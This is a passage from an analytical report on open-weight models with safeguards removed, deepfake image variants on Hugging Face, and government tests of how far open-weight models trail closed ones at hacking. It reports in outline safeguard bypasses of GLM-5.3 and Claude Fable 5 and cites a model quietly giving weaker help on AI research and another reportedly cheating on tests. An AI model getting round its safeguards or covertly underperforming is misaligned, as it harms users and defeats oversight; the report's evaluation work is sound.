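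| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | The same originals plus copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | Spring 2026 | Models with one label | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The table's figures fall by a quarter between September 2025 and July 2026 because the later searches were narrower. There was almost certainly no such drop in the number of safeguard-removed models, since 10a Labs recorded its fastest growth in the middle of that period. The two journalists' figures also don't show growth of 500 models in a few months, because one covers a single label and the other covers three.

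Comparisons within a single source are more useful. NPR's figures show a tenfold increase under one label, though some of that may come from publishers switching to a newly popular method. 10a Labs' monthly figures show nearly a fourfold increase in originals made by any method. The number is clearly rising fast, but the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found are less than 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face.

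The timing of the growth gives little support to displacement. Sokhansanj found that new altered models appeared in waves after the release of major open-weight families, and slowed in mid-2025 when there were fewer notable releases. The later acceleration followed the new tool. Publishers seem to have responded to better base models or easier methods. People might still have wanted these models because flagships refused their requests, but the counts offer no evidence of this.

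### Downloads and users

Downloads come closer to measuring use. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million for the 8,608 repositories, although figures were missing for about a tenth of them. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million. Models from five accounts made up 60.6 per cent of the downloads, and models from twenty accounts made up 85.8 per cent. The study's abstract attributes the 60.6 per cent to the top 5 per cent of accounts, or about 65 accounts, which must be a slip because the top twenty already had a much larger share.

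Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of people who download these models. Downloads can overstate the number of users, since someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, and an enthusiast may try five compressed versions. They can also understate it, since people can share files or get them from other sites, and a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj thought this last case was rare, having found only one such model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models.

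Even a count of users would not show how many use modified models to cause harm. Some users want a model that will write erotic fiction or discuss crime for a novel, some are researchers, and others run criminal services on these models. Repository and download counts can't be used to tell these groups apart.

Some downloaders are themselves victims. Düzgün found five repositories with malicious files, including two that hid a program for taking control of the user's computer. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total, and at least four were advertised as uncensored.

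### Image models that depict real people

A variant's purpose is much clearer when its maker trained it to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 such variants that anyone could download. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

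The Oxford researchers collected every Civitai variant tagged "Celebrity", which they had found almost always meant a realistic model of an identifiable person. They also reviewed 15,349 variants of two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,000 deepfake variants they studied more closely, 96 per cent depicted women, and none of the descriptions suggested that the subject had consented.

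For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images. They instead judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description, many of which indicated sexual use despite the sites' rules. The 15 million downloads don't measure the number of abusive images, because some downloaders may have wanted only a harmless portrait, while a variant downloaded once can generate any number of abusive images.

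Unlike language models whose refusals have been removed, these variants are dangerous mainly because of a capability their makers have added. The makers usually add a small adapter that teaches the model a new face, which takes as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Kapoor and colleagues had this sort of variant in mind when they judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable.

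Image models also provide a documented case of displacement, though between websites rather than from flagships to derivatives. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Civitai had been hosting roughly the number that Hawkins and colleagues found, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. This rough estimate excludes private collections. It also counts only how many models moved, and a single upload is enough to make a popular model available to everyone again.

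More recent tools don't need a separate variant for each victim. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published an investigation into image-editing tools on Hugging Face's Spaces, which are small applications that people use through a browser without downloading anything. The researchers tested the most popular of these tools, as of 25 June, on an AI-generated photograph of a woman (Moon, 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*). Seven of the top nine removed her clothes in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

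AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and monitored what people asked for. Its summary, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), reports that 73 per cent of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83 per cent (about 60 per cent of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the target in 95 per cent of cases and minors in 6.7 per cent.

This is better evidence of harmful demand than any download count, because it records what people tried to do. But it covers only people who had chosen this kind of tool, and Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) note in their full report that the findings rely partly on judgements by a language model. The percentages also don't show whether mainstream services had refused these users first.

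The investigation also doesn't show that anyone had removed safeguards from the models behind these tools. An open-weight image model may comply with harmful requests as released if nobody adds a filter. Hugging Face could have applied safeguards because the tools ran on its service, but AI Forensics found evidence of moderation in only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited. This failure of oversight is harder to excuse than it would be for a model running on someone's home computer.

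### Hugging Face's policy and how it applies it

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes. The company therefore has to judge what a publisher intended, often from little more than a name and a description. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face intervenes against such models only when users report them.

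Hugging Face's removals are inconsistent. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Another GLM-5.3 from the same publisher stayed on the site, with a claimed refusal rate of only 7.5 per cent on harmful requests, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account still offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its makers said had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others. Because the rule depends so heavily on wording, publishers can get round it by describing the same model less candidly.

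The company has been similarly uneven with image models, where its rules are clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* gave it links to models of celebrities, including teenagers, and the company removed some of them but left others up. By contrast, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's malicious repositories by 29 November 2026, two days after the findings appeared. Malware is an easier case because nobody defends it and a scanner can identify the file, but even then one of the infected files was still available from another site.

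Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission and French authorities. In the United States, a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what review an image-editing Space had to pass before the public could use it.

### The defence of models without refusals

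Hugging Face's reluctance to ban all models with their safeguards removed has a reasonable basis, because a model that refuses to discuss malware or explosives is a poor tool for some security and police work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that people can use models without safeguards to catch criminals and for cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

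The developer of a popular removal tool argues that AI models are tools for retrieving information, much like search engines, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He says most demand for models without refusals comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's reporting. The counts of repositories and downloads can't confirm or refute that claim.

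Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies in the same summary that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help defenders and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he considers that different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

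Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, would like a middle option between a model its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions left. A security firm, for example, might need a model that discusses malware but not one that also helps with bioweapons. Hugging Face can already make users accept conditions before they download a model, and it could require more than clicking to accept. Stricter requirements would suit legitimate researchers better than a ban, but would do little about the copies already on other sites.

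The defence is much weaker for models trained to produce sexual images of named women without their consent. Hugging Face could remove those models without deciding whether a model should refuse questions about malware.

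## Tests of how far open-weight models trail restricted ones

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything new, so an uncensored copy can rarely do much more than the original. The best open-weight models therefore set a rough upper limit on what most derivatives can do. To measure how far these models trail the safeguarded flagships, evaluators find the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between their releases.

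The lag between restricted and open-weight models is the time before people can get a safeguarded capability without the safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attack programs by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

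### The British estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American models.

The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suit a technically minded newcomer, and the hardest eight usually require someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

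The other main test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

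These results put the lag at four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run on the network with the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of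 one with Opus, though that wouldn't help much if every run stalled in the same place.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also warns against applying the result beyond hacking. In the biology scores that Meta published with Muse Glimmer, for instance, the open-weight Kimi K3 did slightly better than Meta's closed flagship on three of four tests.

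### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months.

CAISI combines many tests into one scale using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. A 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about ten times in eleven.

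The individual scores show how much the lag depends on the choice of test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
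| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Building attacks on known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up on the public mathematics and science tests, where every model scores above 90 per cent. It is far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Estimates based only on well-known public tests would probably understate the lag.

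CAISI switched off the American models' hosted safeguards for these comparisons, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. It tested refusals separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. An attacker who assigns such tasks without stating a criminal purpose would therefore have little need for a copy with its safeguards removed.

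Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 on average.

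Kimi K3 was clearly behind on average performance, but it completed the whole network in one of its ten runs. The two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of their ten. For someone who needs to succeed only once and can keep trying, the one complete run may matter more than the average.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai trained the new model in longer and more varied task environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, these included controlled environments where the model practised finding flaws.

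Post-training is a kind of large-scale fine-tuning, so this is directly relevant to derivatives. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and a well-funded team elsewhere could in principle have trained the model further for the same purpose. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But GLM-5.3 suggests that derivatives can become much more capable than the released model if their developers have good enough practice environments. Few teams outside the leading laboratories are likely to have them.

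In the staged release described earlier, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence.

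The two-week delay gave defenders some extra time, but only about an eighth of a four-month lag. The restriction on sensitive functions applies only on the hosted service, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the published weights.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, succeeding between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post on the Anthropic study, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

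Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own models, so it has a commercial reason to present an open rival as reckless. But it has no obvious commercial reason to tell customers that a much cheaper rival is nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. Other testers have also found the safeguards weak. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that when the security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's official release in October, the model refused none of the offensive tasks. None of these testers needed a derivative to get the model's help.

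### Reconciling GLM-5.3's scores

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Z.ai's results show a far higher score for GLM-5.3 but a wider gap, mostly because the two companies counted different things and compared GLM-5.3 with different models.

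*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that contains it, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Software checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like.

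Z.ai's figure of 54.4 per cent is the average share of the 16 capabilities achieved, or 8.7 out of 16, so a model gets credit for a partial attack. Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Vonk gives the exact numbers as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 in 410 for Mythos Preview, which would be ten attempts at each flaw.

Most of the remaining difference comes from which restricted model GLM-5.3 is compared with. In July, CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent, using the same kind of scoring as Z.ai. GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent is just below that, much as 12 per cent is just below 14. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to April's restricted model but well behind June's.

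*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the test again in October. On the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 out of 16, below GLM-5.2. According to the records, the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the researchers changed three settings, mostly concerning whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34.

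| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54% (8.70 of 16) | Mythos 5: 78% | Average share of the 16 capabilities |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52% (8.34 of 16) | Opus 4.8: 33%; GLM-5.2: 21% | The same, usually with one attempt per flaw |
| CAISI | 61% (9.8 of 16) | | The same, taking the best of three attempts |
| Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% | Share of attempts that produced a complete attack |

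The Japanese retest confirms Z.ai's figure fairly closely. GLM-5.3 reached the highest tier on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The whole test cost about $679 at listed prices, or $85 for each of those eight flaws. An evaluator who had stopped at the 0.61 would have reported that the lag was growing, which is a reason to be cautious about every other score.

Z.ai's other headline result is less informative. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, in which a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had already judged scores on that test to be close to the practical maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

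GLM-5.3 also seems to have improved mostly at attacking known flaws, which is a different skill from finding new ones. In a test by Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, GLM-5.3 found 13.9 per cent of the flaws, about the same as Opus 4.8's 14.3 per cent but below GLM-5.2's 16.0 per cent. GLM-5.3 cost $0.15 per real flaw and Opus 4.8 cost $1.04, according to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. A defender with a lot of code to check might reasonably prefer the cheaper model.

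GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated network scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on attacks on a whole network.

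A derivative's effectiveness relative to the flagship, e in the worked example, therefore has no single value even within hacking. Anthropic's count would give 50/56, or about 0.9, for building a browser attack with GLM-5.3. Kimi K3's average progress through The Last Ones gives 17/28.5, or about 0.6. But if only a complete takeover is useful to the attacker, one success in ten against seven in ten gives about 0.14. These ratios don't measure harm. They also describe the original open-weight models, so they are closer to an upper limit for most altered copies.

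### Undefended networks and known flaws

One objection to these tests is that they are too easy. The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the end. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten further runs would give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, each failed run would give defenders a chance to notice the attacker and shut them out.

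This objection weakens alarming claims about what the models could do in practice more than it weakens the estimates of the lag, because the closed models faced the same easy conditions. Real defences might still widen the lag by holding back open-weight models more than closed ones. A model that succeeds seven times in ten may get in before anyone notices, but one that succeeds once in ten probably won't.

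AISI has since built three networks with stronger security measures. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched Anthropic's restricted June model on all three. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. In this case at least, the stronger security measures did not lengthen the open-weight model's lag.

A weakness of ExploitBench is that all 41 flaws are already public and fixed, so information about them may have been in a model's training data. Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of GLM-5.3's successes in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code. Closed models also use memorised code. Japan's institute adds that an attack on V8 alone doesn't get through all the protections of a complete browser.

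Some evidence does come from real software. Vonk reports that an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a copy of a popular browser for a day, supervising it for less than an hour. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the same model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

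Lee's result complicates the idea that the lag gives defenders time. A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers, and in the meantime attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Software makers can use the lag well only if they also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AsiaOne reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a longer lag using a combined index of hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind closed models.

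The two evaluators used different tests and may also have measured the gap from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". A closed model released in April was six months old by then, but had been only four months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag in months |
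|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Combined hacking tests | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking assessment | About 4 |
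| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Combined hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three better-protected networks | 4, or 5 until its weights were public |

The lag in hacking shortened between 2025 and the middle of 2026 and has stayed about the same since. AISI said in December that the gap had "broadly held". For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag is shorter than the six months CAISI estimated for GLM-5.2, but the two estimates used different methods, so the difference isn't good evidence of a trend.

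The lag held steady even though closed models made an unusually large jump in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. If open-weight developers had only kept up their old pace, the lag should have grown. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months. By late September, four months later, their colleagues at Anthropic reported that such models had arrived.

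The newest closed models may have pulled ahead again. AsiaOne reported that in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, though the two sets of tests were not identical. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed model from June, but neither it nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

The best closed models may therefore be much more capable than the best open-weight models at the moment, even though the lag in months has not grown, because each month of lag covers a bigger difference when closed models improve faster. No one can yet say how many months open-weight models trail GPT-6 Astra in hacking, since evaluators can only date a lag once an open-weight model has caught up. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos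 5 within about four months, but that is only one case.

Most people who use derivatives will wait longer than that. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 320 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, far more than a home graphics card can hold. The typical safeguard-removed model on Hugging Face has about 8 billion weights, and none of these evaluators measured how far models of that size trail the flagships.

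## What laboratories' own tiers and policies cover

Developers choose which of their models get the strictest safeguards, and their policies and launch documents show which models do not. The companies wrote these documents and often ran the tests themselves. Anthropic has published its reasoning for several of these choices, including one that gave a flagship stricter safeguards than the model released alongside it.

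### Why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 got different safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and kept Claude Sonnet 4 on its baseline, ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the difference. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block weapons-related material. It also adds monitoring for attempts to bypass the safeguards and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

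The extra checks on use apply only to those weapons. Anthropic didn't intend the stricter tier to hinder someone planning a fraud or breaking into a network.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. It also required ASL-3 whenever the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below that level. Anthropic decided that it could show this for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

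The main evidence was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated

uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

The control group averaged 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. The table shows the resulting uplift figures and other biology results that Anthropic published.

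| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 2.53 | 1.70 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Low concern below 0.50; high concern above 0.80 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Same as task 1 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, which made it acceptable by Anthropic's own threshold. The company judged the result too close to the threshold to be sure and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, Opus 4's uplift would have reached 2.8. The upper threshold could not have been reached in this trial, because even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4.

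Sonnet 4 had a wider margin, since the control average would have had to fall to 15 per cent for it to reach 2.8. But Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. Sonnet 4 also scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, the range in which Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Deloitte's experts then questioned both models at length and found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

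The results support treating the two models differently, but they don't show that Sonnet 4, the less guarded one, was harmless. With its safeguards off, it raised the average score by 17 percentage points. Anthropic accepted that risk partly because every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures. Because Sonnet 4 is a closed model, someone outside the company would also have had to bypass its refusals to get the same help.

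### One model with two sets of safeguards

By June 2026, Anthropic was also setting different safeguards for different users of a single model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public and Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations.

Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and signs that someone is collecting answers to distil the model. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a weaker model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests as well, because it preferred annoying some customers to missing an attack.

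The classifiers did well in early tests. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known ways to get round safeguards. A reward programme for outside testers ran for more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

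Anthropic did not at first tell users about every restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes an outcry over a passage in the model's safety documentation, which said that the model would, without notifying the user, give less effective help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Hidden limits like this make it harder for outsiders to compare safeguards on different models.

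### The order to suspend Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

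If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a heavily guarded flagship while leaving weaker models that could do the same thing. This is a good example of critics' complaint that officials watch the flagship and overlook what other models can do. But the government may have worried less about those particular flaws than about what else the bypass could unlock in a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in showing the bypass was minor.

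The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, and the system sent those requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. One proposed criterion is how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. This is a form of marginal risk with the same moving baseline, so the same bypass of a flagship will score as less severe as weaker and unguarded models improve.

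### Whether the fallback leaves risk in the weaker model

The fallback gives an attacker nothing new, because anyone who wanted Opus 4.8's help could have chosen it directly. But Fable 5's safeguards stop where the weaker model takes over, so the risk then depends on how much Opus 4.8 can do and how well Anthropic guards it.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This is too simple, because Opus 4.8 could reproduce what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. Anthropic replies that this was routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked only because its classifiers err on the side of caution. Axios' claim and the Amazon result could both be true if Opus 4.8 can handle the milder blocked requests but not the worst ones.

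The browser tests described earlier support that reading, because Opus 4.8 scored well below Mythos Preview and rarely reached the most serious level of attack. The open-weight GLM-5.3 reached that level more often than Opus 4.8. So by August, someone seeking help with such attacks had a better option than Opus 4.8 and could run it without any hosted safeguards.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. It ran those tests in a mode that blocked risky requests outright, whereas in the normal product Opus 4.8 would have answered them. The result shows that the classifiers blocked access to Fable 5's own abilities, but it doesn't measure how much help an attacker could get from the whole system.

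Anthropic disclosed much less about the safeguards on Opus 4.8. It said that its classifiers had long blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. It also said that the older Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, and that the outside partner had found Fable 5 more robust than Opus 4.8 against hacking misuse. It didn't say in the launch announcement which hacking requests, if any, Opus 4.8 blocked. Opus 4.8 was clearly less guarded against hacking than Fable 5, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

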